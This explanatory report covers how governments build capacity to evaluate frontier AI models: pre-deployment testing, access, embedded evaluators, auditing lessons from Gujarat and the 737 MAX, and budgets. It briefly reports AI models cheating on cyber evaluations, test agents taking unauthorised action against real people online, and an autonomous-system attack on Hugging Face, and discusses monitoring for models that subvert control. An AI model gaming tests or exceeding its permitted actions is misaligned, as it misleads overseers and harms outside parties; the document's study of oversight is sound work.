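# Building government technical capacity to evaluate frontier AI systems

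## What does a government AI evaluator do, and which governments have one?

A government AI evaluator, or state evaluator, is a public body that tests the most capable AI models with its own technical staff. Britain and the United States announced the first two in November 2023, and at least seven other jurisdictions have since set up something similar. Nearly all of these bodies can test a model only if its developer agrees. They report their findings to the developer and their own government, and sometimes publish them.

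The British body is the AI Security Institute (AISI), part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. It was called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025. Its American counterpart, in the Commerce Department, has had three names in three years. It began as the US AI Safety Institute, became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in 2025, and by November 2026 was the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). The latest name follows the federal government's switch from "artificial intelligence" to "super intelligence", which Terrill (2026) reported in *What AI's rebrand to 'super intelligence' means for the Pentagon*. This report calls the American body "the US centre" under all three names.

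A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, so a model can leave the frontier without changing. The governments that signed the Bletchley Declaration, at an AI safety summit in Britain in November 2023, used the term for models that "match or exceed the capabilities present in today's most advanced models" (quoted in Araujo, Fort and Guest, *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes*, 2024). UK AISI could look at the computing used to train new systems as a rough guide to which would reach the frontier, but it acknowledged in *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* (October 2024) that this method could miss other systems that pose a risk.

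An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do, how it behaves, or how well its safeguards hold. To measure what a model can do, testers might have it try to break into a practice computer network or troubleshoot a laboratory procedure. To measure behaviour, they watch whether it does things nobody asked for. Developers train models to refuse dangerous requests and add filters that block them, so to test safeguards, testers look for ways to get the forbidden answer anyway. A good result on one kind of test is weak evidence about the others. For example, a model's safeguards can be strong or weak whether it knows a lot or a little about pathogens.

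Pre-deployment testing is evaluation by an outside body before the developer releases the model. It is useful because the developer can still change the safeguards before launch, but it has to be done quickly. To deal with this, AISI planned in 2024 to test in tiers. Automated tests come first and take a few days. If they show a worrying jump in ability, specialists spend a week or two probing the model by hand. For the most serious cases, AISI reserved full attack exercises and trials that compare people using the model with people using ordinary tools such as internet search. These can take several weeks.

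### One test from start to finish

In late 2024 AISI and the US centre jointly tested OpenAI's o1 model. The model is now far behind the frontier, but the two institutes' detailed account of their procedure shows the order of the steps in an evaluation.

The US centre's parent agency, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), first arranged access through agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic, under which it would see their major new models before and after release. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), those agreements did not provide for telling the public about the tests, and they did not include some other frontier companies.

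OpenAI then gave both institutes access to an early version of o1 for a limited period before the model's release on 5 December 2024. This version lacked some of the safeguards planned for the public one. It also made errors when using software tools and formatting its answers, according to the institutes' technical report (US AISI and UK AISI 2024). Such errors matter to a tester because a model that cannot operate a tool will fail a hacking task however much it knows about hacking.

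Each institute ran its own tests in hacking, biology, and software and AI development. For hacking, the US centre used Cybench, a public set of 40 problems that Stanford researchers had drawn from professional competitions. In each problem, the model must find a hidden piece of text, the "flag", by exploiting a weakness in a computer system. Staff fixed bugs in some of the problems and built an agent, software that lets a model act in steps. At each step, the software sends the model the task, a list of tools and a record of everything so far. It then turns the model's reply into a command, runs it inside a sealed-off virtual computer and adds the result to the record. This repeats until the model submits the flag or has produced 100 messages.

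Staff first tried the tests on a small development set of tasks, read through the results for faults, and adjusted the prompts and the environment. They then ran the full set, found that some faults remained, went back to the development set, and ran everything again. Testers keep the two sets separate because tuning an agent on the tasks used to score it would inflate the score.

Each model attempted every Cybench problem ten times, for a total of 400 attempts per model. The US centre reported Pass@10, the share of problems a model solved at least once in ten tries, and Pass@1, the share of all tries that succeeded. Pass@10 is relevant to an attacker who can see whether an attempt worked and try again. On Pass@10, o1 scored 45% and the best of the older models in the comparison scored 35%. On Pass@1, the scores were 35% and 30%.

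On the first measure, one model solved 18 problems and the other solved 14. The institutes estimated uncertainty by dividing the standard deviation of the scores across tasks by the square root of the number of tasks minus one. For a score of 45% on 40 problems, the uncertainty is about eight percentage points either way, so a four-problem gap is weak evidence that the higher-scoring model is better at hacking. The pattern of solved problems is more informative. NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model* reports that o1 solved every problem that any of the older models had solved, plus three in cryptography that none of them had.

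Specialists from the US centre, the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency then read the transcripts, the step-by-step records of what the models had tried. They judged how hard and realistic the problems were, and where the models looked strong or weak for real attacks. Reading transcripts has become more important since. UK AISI's *Updates on AISI's work* reports a July 2026 finding that models had cheated in every one of its cyber capability evaluations, so a solved problem may not demonstrate the skill that the testers meant to measure.

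Both institutes gave OpenAI their initial findings before it released o1, and published on 18 December, thirteen days after the release. AISI did not publish its biology results. The published documents also give different figures for one British hacking score, which is 46% in the technical report and 36% in NIST's summary. Neither institute judged the model as a whole, and they warned readers not to treat the results as a sign that o1 was safe or fit for release. AISI had already explained why in its October 2024 account, saying it thought the science was too young for an outside tester to certify anything.

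The tests have since grown much larger. In April 2026, UK AISI tested Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, on a simulated company network that an attacker needs 32 steps to take over, which AISI estimated would take a human 20 hours. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that the model took over the whole network in three of ten attempts, the first model to do so, and completed an average of 22 steps. The network had no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so AISI could not say whether the model would succeed against a well-guarded target.

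### Which governments have one, and what they can demand

The table lists the main bodies as of late 2026. "Asks" means that the body can see an unreleased model only if the developer agrees.

| Jurisdiction | Body | Compels or asks |
|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | AI Security Institute (AISI) | Asks |
| United States | The US centre (CAISSI), Commerce Department | Asks |
| European Union | AI Office, part of the European Commission | Can compel |
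| Japan | AI Safety Institute, founded February 2024 | Asks |
| Singapore | Digital Trust Centre, an existing research body with a new safety role | Asks |
| South Korea | AI Safety Institute, in a state-funded research laboratory | Asks |
| Canada | Canadian AI Safety Institute | Asks |
| France | INESIA, a grouping of existing state bodies | Asks |
| China | A network of research organisations | Asks; a separate regulator can compel |

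A developer can refuse to let Britain's AISI test a model before release. Anthropic did so in September 2026 with Claude Mythos 5.1, as Ticong (2026), citing the Financial Times, reported in *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*. AISI had tested the previous version, Mythos 5. By the end of 2025 it had tested more than 30 frontier models from various developers, according to Beaumont (2025), then its director, in *Our 2025 year in review*. Neither Anthropic nor AISI has said that their relationship is over, or whether AISI will get the model later.

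The US centre is in the same legal position. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) says it has voluntary agreements with major developers to test models before release for national security risks, mainly in hacking, biology and chemical weapons. According to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* page, its remit is to lead the unclassified evaluations.

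Classified testing is a separate track, and it is also voluntary. Under Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed in June 2026, the government asks developers for up to 30 days' access to a powerful model before they give it to their first outside partners. The director of the National Security Agency sets the secret threshold for which models count and decides which ones meet it. In the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), Mingyan Liu criticises giving one person both roles. The White House finished the track's rules in August but did not release them, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). In November it declined to hand over key documents to a nonprofit that had sued for them, as The Information reported in *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

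The US government can still act against a model that alarms it. The Congressional Research Service notes that the administration required Anthropic to suspend access to a frontier model with advanced hacking abilities. But that requirement came from elsewhere in the government, and the US centre has no power of its own to compel developers.

The EU's AI Office is the only regulator in the table. It oversees the AI market under the EU's AI Act and has a unit for AI safety. Article 92 of the Act lets the Commission demand access to a general-purpose model to evaluate it, and a developer that refuses risks a fine. France's own body only asks for access, but developers that sell in France are also subject to the AI Office's oversight.

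Less is public about the others. In October 2024 Araujo and colleagues found that the Japanese institute, like the first British and American institutes, had no regulatory powers. They could not find enough information to describe how the bodies in Singapore and Canada worked, and South Korea's institute opened after their survey. They judged that the Chinese network had weak links to government. China's Cyberspace Administration holds the state's power over models, and since 2023 it has required security assessments of many generative AI services before companies offer them to the public.

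Most of these governments also meet in the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, which began as a network of AI safety institutes. Its members compare methods and run joint trials, but the network has no authority over developers. In a 2025 exercise on AI agents, Singapore led the work on fraud and leaked data, and Britain led the work on hacking. The network last met in Seoul in July 2026.

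Evaluators do not need permission to test the large class of models whose developers publish the weights, the numbers that make a model work. Anyone can download and test these models. The US centre assessed GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, this way in 2026. But such a test comes after release, when nobody can withdraw the model.

### The five parts of technical capacity

A government evaluator's technical capacity consists of people, access to models, computing power, secure facilities, and the authority to test models and have someone act on the results. The o1 test needed all of the first four to produce a useful result. If the evaluator lacks authority, a developer can refuse to take part in a test or ignore its findings.

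Anyone can download and run Cybench, but the US centre needed skilled people to understand what the model's score meant. They had to examine the failed attempts, recognise that a formatting fault was to blame, and rewrite the software around the model. The centre still lacked some of the expertise it needed, so it borrowed hacking specialists from the security agencies and biology specialists from the National Institutes of Health and the Department of Homeland Security.

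Evaluators may get no access to a model, as with Mythos 5.1, or access too limited to be useful. A model that refuses to attempt a hacking task scores zero, but that score doesn't show whether it could have done the task. AISI therefore wants a version that hasn't been trained to refuse, the ability to switch off the other safeguards, and the means to train the model further. It also wants regular conversations with the engineers who know the model best. Access can also be too short. Both institutes wrote that more time with o1 would have allowed clearer conclusions.

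Computing power limits how thoroughly evaluators can test a model. In the o1 test, they spent much less than it would have cost to pay a human for the same tasks, and warned that the results might therefore understate what the model could do. The Mythos Preview test allowed up to 100 million tokens (fragments of words) for each attempt on the simulated network, and the model was still improving when it reached the limit. An evaluator that can afford only a small fraction of that will underestimate what a well-funded attacker could do with the model. UK AISI has priority access to Britain's national computing programme for this kind of work.

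Secure facilities protect companies' commercial secrets, and OpenAI would probably not have lent an unreleased product to an office that leaked. The facilities also protect the tests, some of which amount to instructions for drawing dangerous abilities out of a model. AISI gives each company and exercise a code name and lets staff see only what their role requires. Evaluators now also need to contain the models. In July 2026, according to UK AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), agents in a hacking test took unauthorised action against real people and organisations on the open internet. The institute halted all related evaluations and disabled its staff's access to the most capable models.

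The last part, authority, was almost entirely missing from the o1 test. OpenAI took part voluntarily, received the findings, and could release the model whatever they were. Voluntary tests can still be useful. Anthropic, for example, has changed its defences after AISI found ways around them. But the benefit depends on the developer being willing to act on the findings, and an evaluator without legal powers has nothing to test when a developer declines to take part.

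Governments can buy computers and build secure rooms, but specialists are harder to hire and keep because the companies whose models need testing want the same people. Those companies also supply the models and often the staff, which makes it difficult for an evaluator to stay independent of them. AISI's chief technology officer, for example, used to lead a team at OpenAI. An evaluator also has to survive changes of minister and political priorities for long enough to build up its skills and records. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) reported that in November 2026 the US centre had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research.

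## Why should a government test models itself instead of relying on companies or paid auditors?

The usual reason for a government to build its own testing team is that officials who depend on a developer's claims have no good way to judge them. A government needs a reason because such a team requires scarce specialists and, in most countries, a developer's permission to test an unreleased model. Companies also already test their own models, and some have begun to let outside evaluators into their offices.

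### What developers know and officials don't

Before release, a developer knows more about its model than anyone else. It has watched the model during training and seen which tests went badly, while officials see what the company chooses to show them. The developer also earns money from the release, but much of the harm from a bad one would fall on other people, such as patients at a hospital whose computers an attacker shut down with the model's help.

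Suppose a release would earn a developer $1 billion but has a 1% chance of causing a disaster that does $500 billion in damage. The expected damage is $5 billion. But if the company would go bankrupt after paying out $50 billion, its own expected loss is only $0.5 billion, so it expects to profit from the release even if the public would be better off without it. An official who wanted to step in would need to know the probability of disaster, and the company holds most of the evidence about it.

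Developers lose money through lawsuits and lost customers for some of their mistakes, and the case for government testing doesn't depend on developers lying. In August 2026 Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research, though not yet by a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this with the private version of the same report, in which the company's central estimate was just below two and it considered a figure above two plausible. METR, a Californian nonprofit that tests frontier models, read the private version and calculated that one of Anthropic's main indicators implied a factor of 1.97. The public statement was defensible, but an official who had read only that statement would have been more confident than the company was that the factor was below two.

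Anthropic says in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it can't publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help malicious users and some, such as details of computing and training, is commercially sensitive.

The release of Claude Mythos in spring 2026 caught much of the American government unprepared. According to the Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank in Washington, the White House hurriedly set up a task force across several agencies after Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 showed a large jump in the ability to carry out cyberattacks unaided. The Treasury and the Federal Reserve called bank chiefs to an impromptu meeting. Weeks after the release, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, which defends critical infrastructure, still had no access to Mythos. There had been warnings for more than a year that models were approaching this level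 of cyber ability.

IFP blames the government's limited knowledge of frontier models on a lack of expert staff. Companies keep much of what they know about these models secret because of competition, and what becomes public circulates among specialists and seldom reaches the agencies. Briefings to policymakers are rare and tend to be general. Nobody has the resources to work on some important questions, such as whether AI systems already running on the government's classified networks have weaknesses an attacker could exploit.

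IFP is campaigning for a bigger budget for the US centre, but by its own account the United States already had a state evaluator when Mythos arrived, which complicates its case. IFP replies that the centre's budget of about $15 million a year was too small for the work it had been given. That may be true, but more testers at the centre would not by themselves have given the cybersecurity agency access to the model. Britain's AISI did have access and published its own measurements of Mythos Preview's hacking ability in April, so at least one government could compare the developer's account with its own results.

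### When the inspected company pays the inspector

When governments lack information about companies, they often require the companies to hire an auditor. The best evidence on how this works comes from factories in the Indian state of Gujarat, where Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues ran a two-year randomised trial with the state's pollution regulator (*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, 2013).

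Gujarat's High Court introduced the audits in 1996 because people thought the regulator's own inspections were failing. Each highly polluting plant had to hire an auditor to measure its pollution in three seasons of the year and report to both the plant and the regulator. Audit teams had to renew their certificates every two years, no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years running, and an auditor who filed false reports could lose the right to work. But plants were paying about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit that would have cost around 40,000 to carry out properly at a typical textile plant, so Duflo and colleagues inferred that many auditors weren't taking all the measurements.

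The trial covered 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat, most of them textile factories. In the control group, plants went on choosing and paying their own auditors. The researchers randomly put about half of the plants into a treatment group and changed four things there:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to accept that auditor.
- The auditor's fee came from a central fund. In the first year it was a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and leave a small profit.
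- Technical staff from engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings. They arrived unannounced, typically about ten days after the auditor, and measured the same pollutants in the same places.
- In the second year, the fee depended on accuracy. The half of auditors whose readings best matched the colleges' received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

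Near the end of the second year, the colleges also re-measured some of the control plants. The results had no consequences for the auditors, but they showed the researchers how inaccurate the ordinary system was.

For particles in the air, auditors reported that 93% of control plants were within the legal limit, but only 41% of the colleges' readings were. The auditors' figures also clustered suspiciously, with 73% falling between three-quarters of the limit and the limit itself, compared with 19% of the colleges' readings. Across all pollutants, auditors falsely reported about 29% of readings as legal.

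The treatment reduced that share by 23 percentage points, or about 80%. Some false reporting continued, and suspiciously many particle readings still fell just under the limit. In the second year, 15 of the 34 audit firms worked in both groups, and these firms reported higher pollution at plants where they worked under the new rules than at their other plants, so the improvement didn't come from picking better auditors.

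Actual pollution also fell. In a separate survey about six months after the last audits, the average reading at treatment plants was 0.21 standard deviations lower than at control plants. The reduction was clearest in water pollution, and the effect on air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance. A few very dirty control plants account for part of the difference, which shrinks to 0.11 standard deviations when the researchers cap the most extreme 1% of readings. The share of readings within the legal limits barely changed, because the plants that cleaned up most had started far above them. The regulator reserved its harshest penalties for these plants, so they also had the most to lose.

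The experiment can't show which part of the treatment made reporting more accurate, because every plant in the treatment group got the whole package and the sample was too small to split further. Some evidence suggests that paying auditors for accuracy helped. Reported pollution at plants in the treatment group had been falling through the first year, then jumped by 0.26 standard deviations at the start of the second, just when that pay began. The change wasn't randomised, so something else could have caused the jump, but control plants had no such jump. There is weaker evidence that repeat measurements helped, since audit firms reported more accurately at control plants if their clients had recently had one. Extra income alone can't explain the results, because firms that earned it continued to under-report at their control plants.

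Duflo and colleagues also argue that the parts depend on one another. A randomly assigned auditor can still take a bribe if nobody repeats the measurements. Repeat measurements do little if plants can keep hiring auditors known for leniency. An auditor whose fee doesn't cover the cost of sampling has a reason to invent the numbers.

The trial is strong evidence against letting a company choose and pay its own inspector, but weaker evidence for testing by the state. Colleges did the re-checking, the researchers handled the assignments, and the state inspections that came before the audits had been disappointing. The regulator mainly contributed its power to punish. In the year before the trial, it had cut off water or electricity to about a tenth of these plants.

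Evaluating AI would also be harder for a government than running the audits in Gujarat, where everyone agreed on what to measure, how to measure it and what the limit was. The AI risk researcher Ajeya Cotra warns in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that talk of auditing AI companies is premature, because there are no settled methods for measuring whether a model might try to undermine human control, and companies don't make standardised claims that an auditor could confirm or refute. An engineering college in Gujarat could repeat a water sample by following the standard procedure, but someone repeating an AI evaluation must first decide whether it was the right test.

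### When the company's own staff act for the regulator

American aviation regulators took delegation further than Gujarat did. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has never had enough engineers to check every part of every airliner, so for decades it has authorised people outside the agency to approve some designs. The FAA used to appoint these people individually, but from 2009 a scheme called Organization Designation Authorization let Boeing select and manage its own, who remained on Boeing's payroll. Boeing had about 1,500 of them, and the FAA office that oversaw them had about 45 staff.

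Boeing's 737 MAX went through this system. It had flight-control software called MCAS that could push the nose down without a command from the pilots, based on a single sensor. False readings triggered MCAS on a Lion Air flight in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019. Both planes crashed, killing 346 people.

Boeing first told the FAA that its MCAS software would act only in rare high-speed manoeuvres. In 2016 Boeing extended the software to lower speeds and let it move the tail surface about four times as far each time it activated. The Transportation Department's inspector general reported in 2020 that the FAA's flight-test staff knew about this change, but key certification engineers and the officials who decided on pilot training said they didn't.

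In October 2019, an international panel with members from the FAA, NASA and nine foreign aviation authorities reported that information about Boeing's MCAS software had reached the FAA in fragments, through groups that had little contact with each other. The FAA office overseeing Boeing knew too little about the software to judge independently whether Boeing's plans for certifying it were adequate.

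In its final report of September 2020, the US House transportation committee put more weight on conflicts of interest. Several Boeing employees acting for the FAA knew about a simulator session in which a company test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond to MCAS and judged the result catastrophic. None of them told the agency. In a 2016 internal Boeing survey, 39% of the authorised staff who answered said they perceived undue pressure. The committee also described cases in which FAA managers sided with Boeing against their own engineers, and in those cases the agency had the necessary skill but didn't use it.

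Not every inquiry blamed delegation. A committee appointed by the transportation secretary concluded in January 2020 that the system of delegation was sound and that the FAA should improve it rather than abandon it. American airlines had an excellent safety record while the FAA was delegating much of its work, and the agency could not have hired enough people to do all of it itself. In December 2020, Congress passed a law that kept delegation but required the FAA to approve the individuals who act on its behalf, and to check a manufacturer's assumptions about how pilots would react before delegating the most critical design decisions.

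The 737 MAX inquiries found that when the design changed, no group at the FAA both knew about the change and understood the whole system well enough to see why it mattered. A state that reads developers' test reports without its own technical staff would have the same weakness, and models change more often than aircraft do. The 737 MAX is only one case, however, and the inquiries don't show how often an overstretched FAA caught similar problems.

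### Private evaluators inside the companies

By late 2026 the main alternative to state testing was for a developer to invite staff from an outside organisation to work inside the company. Supporters argue that testing a finished model shortly before release is too late. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) gives the example of an attack on the company Hugging Face by OpenAI's autonomous systems. The problem arose much earlier in development, so a test of the final version could not have caught it. Other risks depend on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitoring covers everywhere it uses a model.

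Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised in September 2026 to give outside evaluators ongoing access like an employee's, and compared them to the supervisors regulators station inside banks. Sam Altman of OpenAI made a similar promise that month. On 15 October, Anthropic announced that six METR staff had started. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), the company gave them equipment, workspace and the use of internal tools. Anthropic can't veto their reports (Boero, *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, 2026), but it can require them to remove certain sensitive findings. It also works with the biosecurity group SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture, but gives them less access and narrower rights to publish.

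METR had already been reviewing Anthropic's risk reports. One such review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), appeared five days after the announcement but was done under the old terms. It assesses the company's claim that, as of July, its models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe by pursuing aims that nobody had given them. The reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal report. Their best guess was that the claim was right, mainly because the models weren't capable enough to do such damage, and they gave less credit to the company's safeguards or training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and doubted that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if there were one. After seeing examples that the company had withheld from the public version,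 they thought its monitoring was weaker than outsiders could tell.

A second review followed on 5 November, this time with extensive access to private data. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the risk of catastrophe from the July models was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. Earlier in the year, METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* had found that Anthropic's evidence did not adequately support its conclusion on the same subject. So private evaluators can publish findings that a developer won't like, and Anthropic has let them do so.

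OpenAI's programme is more limited. *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which the company published on 16 November, names four assessors, each with its own scope: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. According to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), its team of six will spend four months looking for signs that models try to subvert attempts to control them. Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, has six weeks to examine OpenAI's own tests for behaviour such as deception.

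The most detailed published terms are in Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. OpenAI approves each staff member and decides on each request for more access. It pays for computing but doesn't pay Transluce. Transluce must not publish results about models that exist only inside the company, which outsiders know least about. The full findings go to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, and the terms don't name a government body to receive them. Transluce says that its access isn't comparable to an employee's.

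The companies' control over what their evaluators publish varies:

| Arrangement | What the company can remove | Whether it can block publication | What the evaluator can disclose |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR's October review of Anthropic | Any part | Yes, but it didn't | That Anthropic removed nothing |
| METR's November review of Anthropic | Any non-public information | METR lists no veto | Whether Anthropic removed anything, and whether it mattered to the findings |
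| Transluce at OpenAI | Intellectual property and other non-public information, on request | Only for results on internal-only models | Whether the restrictions affected its conclusions |

OpenAI can also ask its assessors to delay publication. In September, it said it wanted time to fix problems before the public heard about them (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*). Such delays are normal for software flaws, where early publication helps attackers, but they are harder to justify when assessors find that a company's safety claims are unsupported.

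Critics think OpenAI fell well short of Altman's promise. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, told NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the four assessors seemed able to talk to employees, and none could read the company's internal messages. In Apollo's pilot, assessors must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation with an employee the company hasn't approved in advance. OpenAI told NPR that the industry has no standards yet for this kind of work and that the company expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) makes the same criticism but welcomes the pilots because nobody was forcing OpenAI to run them.

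A more basic flaw in the bank comparison is that a bank supervisor works for the state, and the bank can't dismiss them. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR has too few staff and no authority over Anthropic that Anthropic couldn't revoke. Gyges also quotes METR's admission that some of its staff have strong social ties to people at AI companies. Gyges wrote before the October terms and the two autumn reviews, and those reviews are hard to reconcile with the idea that METR simply tells Anthropic what it wants to hear. But the point about authority still holds. In both programmes the developer chooses its evaluators, which is the first thing the Gujarat trial changed.

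### How much must the state do itself?

There is a reasonable case against an in-house team. The team would cost money, compete for staff with organisations that already do this work, and duplicate some of their tests. IFP, which wants a much larger US centre, accepts that industry already excels at measuring models' general abilities, and IFP's cost estimates assign few staff to that task. Developers also know things about their models that a visiting official with a few weeks' access will not learn. If Apollo is right about when serious problems arise, a state team that sees only finished models will miss some of them, and its approval might falsely reassure the public.

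The usual argument for government testing is that a state needs enough skill to check what others tell it. Boeing's engineers knew the 737 MAX far better than the FAA's did, but their knowledge didn't protect passengers because the agency couldn't use it. A government without technical staff can't tell a thorough report from a thin one. It also wouldn't know what to ask an outside evaluator such as METR, or what to do when the evaluator and a developer disagree.

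Some of this work can be done well only by a state. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* credits governments with deep expertise in cybersecurity, intelligence analysis and threat modelling. An intelligence agency knows which weapons programmes are stuck and on which problems, and it won't share this with a nonprofit or a developer. A test of whether a model would help with those problems therefore has to come from inside government. Anthropic has an interest in good relations with the agencies it praises, but the claim is plausible regardless.

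A government can catch habitual misreporting quickly without repeating every test that a developer runs. The Gujarat colleges re-checked only a fifth of readings. If an auditor falsifies five readings and each has an independent 20% chance of being re-checked, the chance that at least one gets checked is 67%. With ten false readings it is 89%. Developers release too few frontier models in a year for a state evaluator to sample one model in five, but it could retest a few of the developer's claims, chosen at random, for each important model.

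That suggests a small core team within government. It would write and run the tests that draw on secret information, and repeat a sample of the tests others run. Some of its staff would need to follow each major model through its changes and see all the information about it, which nobody at the FAA did for MCAS. The core team, rather than developers, would also choose the outside assessors and set their questions. Those assessors could be nonprofits, universities or federally funded research centres. They could do much of the remaining work, and a fee on the industry could pay for it. IFP estimates that even the research on detecting hidden backdoors in models could largely happen outside government.

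IFP's minimal version of the US centre is close to this. It would cost about $26 million a year, compared with $84 million for one that could do everything the government has asked of it. The smaller centre would set basic standards and test new American and foreign models for the most serious risks, including helping people develop weapons or carry out cyberattacks. It would have little capacity to work with industry or other countries, so it might struggle to direct outside assessors as well as run its own tests.

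The effect of re-checks also depends on what happens after a bad result. Auditors in Gujarat became more truthful in the first year, before the researchers explicitly rewarded or penalized accuracy, perhaps because they expected to lose work if a college found their reports false. In Britain and the United States, the developer decides whether the evaluator can test its next model, so a critical finding may harm the evaluator more than the company.

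## How many people and how much money does it take?

Britain plans to spend £60 million (about $80 million) on AISI in the year to March 2027, and AISI has more than 100 technical staff. Congress gave the US centre up to $10 million for fiscal 2026. IFP estimates that a minimal version of the US centre would need $26 million a year and a fully equipped one $84 million.

### What the institutes have now

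AISI's budget comes from its parent department, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT). In its research spending plans, DSIT (2025) allocated AISI £66 million for 2025/26 and £60 million for each of the next four years. The department describes the resulting £240 million between April 2026 and March 2030 as enough to maintain current operations. The figures are a guide, and DSIT may move money between years. If prices rise by 2% a year, AISI's £60 million will buy about 6% less in the last of those four years than in the first.

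The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), a reprint of a New York Times article, says AISI has £360 million of government backing but doesn't say over what period. That is £54 million more than the published budgets from April 2025 to March 2030, which add up to £306 million. The difference could be money from AISI's first years, but that is a guess.

DSIT (2026) reported in July that the AI Security Institute (AISI) had grown to over 100 technical staff. The Star reported in May that it had "roughly 100 employees" in total, which is probably a less exact count. AISI also lists more than £15 million in research grants, so not all of its budget pays for its own staff.

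The American figures differ because some include a loan. For fiscal 2026, which ended in September, Congress told NIST to spend at least $55 million on AI, of which "up to" $10 million was for the US centre, according to Federal Budget IQ. The centre also had a $10 million loan from the Technology Modernization Fund, which finances technology projects across the federal government. IFP counts half the loan in fiscal 2025 and half in fiscal 2026, which brings the 2026 total to the often-quoted $15 million. The loan was mainly for helping federal agencies adopt AI safely, a narrower purpose than the centre's present work.

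The loan period is now over, so $10 million is the better estimate of the funding the centre can count on. ABC News used that figure in November 2026 and put it at about an eighth of AISI's budget, which is consistent with an AISI budget of £60 million at recent exchange rates.

The smaller institutes are harder to compare. In 2024 Canada's government gave its institute an initial C$50 million over five years, or about US$7 million a year. Singapore's Digital Trust Centre started in 2022 with S$50 million, but that was before it became the country's AI safety institute, and the money also paid for other research. The European Commission said in 2025 that its AI Office had more than 125 staff. That total included lawyers, economists and administrators as well as technical staff, because the office enforces the AI Act in addition to testing models.

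### What Congress did with the $27 million request

For fiscal 2027, which began in October 2026, the Trump administration asked Congress for $27 million for the US centre. NIST's *Fiscal Year 2027 Congressional Budget Submission* breaks this into an existing base of $11 million and an increase of $16 million. The administration wanted to cut NIST's total budget by more than half, from $1.85 billion to $854 million, and AI was the only NIST programme it wanted to increase.

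By mid-November, Congress had not settled the matter. The House Appropriations Committee approved its version of the spending bill in May by 32 votes to 28 (*Committee Approves FY27 Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies Appropriations Act*, 2026). A summary by the committee's Democrats puts NIST's research account at $725 million, close to the $729 million requested, but that total doesn't determine the centre's share. The Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) released the text of its own bill on 12 November.

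The government has meanwhile been running on a stopgap bill that lasts until 11 December (Smith, 2026, *House Clears FY2027 CR, Now to the President*). Stopgap bills normally hold agencies near the previous year's funding level and discourage them from starting anything new. The centre therefore began the fiscal year without the money for the extra staff it had planned.

A separate bill would give the centre a permanent basis in law and authorise $20 million a year for 2027 to 2032. The House science committee approved it unanimously in June, but Congress would still have to appropriate the money each year. The sponsor, Representative Jay Obernolte, called $20 million insufficient and proposed $100 million, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). He also proposed lifting the bill's cap on how many technical experts the centre could hire.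 He withdrew both amendments, saying that nobody yet knew the right numbers.

### Pricing a full-sized American centre

IFP's May 2026 estimate of the staff and money needed starts from a salary of $195,200, the top of the ordinary federal pay scale in Washington in 2025. IFP multiplies this by 1.8 to cover benefits and running costs, because NIST's internal spending in 2025 was 1.78 times its salary bill. One post therefore costs about $351,000 a year.

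IFP then prices four areas of work, adds leadership and support staff, and puts 10% on top for other overhead. It sets contracting at 10% of the resulting sum and computing at 8%. The table shows how this reaches $84 million. IFP's main text gives costs rather than headcounts, so the staff numbers are inferred by dividing each staff cost by $351,360. The support line is also inferred, as the amount needed to reach IFP's total.

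| Part of the budget | Cost ($ million) | Posts implied |
|---|---|---|
| Bringing AI experts into government | 3.5 | 10 |
| Developing tests and standards | 24.6 | 70 |
| Running tests and tracking AI progress | 13.7 | 39 |
| Sharing findings, international standards and work with industry | 10.2 | 29 |
| Leadership and support | 12.7 | 36 |
| Other overhead (10% of the staff costs above) | 6.5 | |
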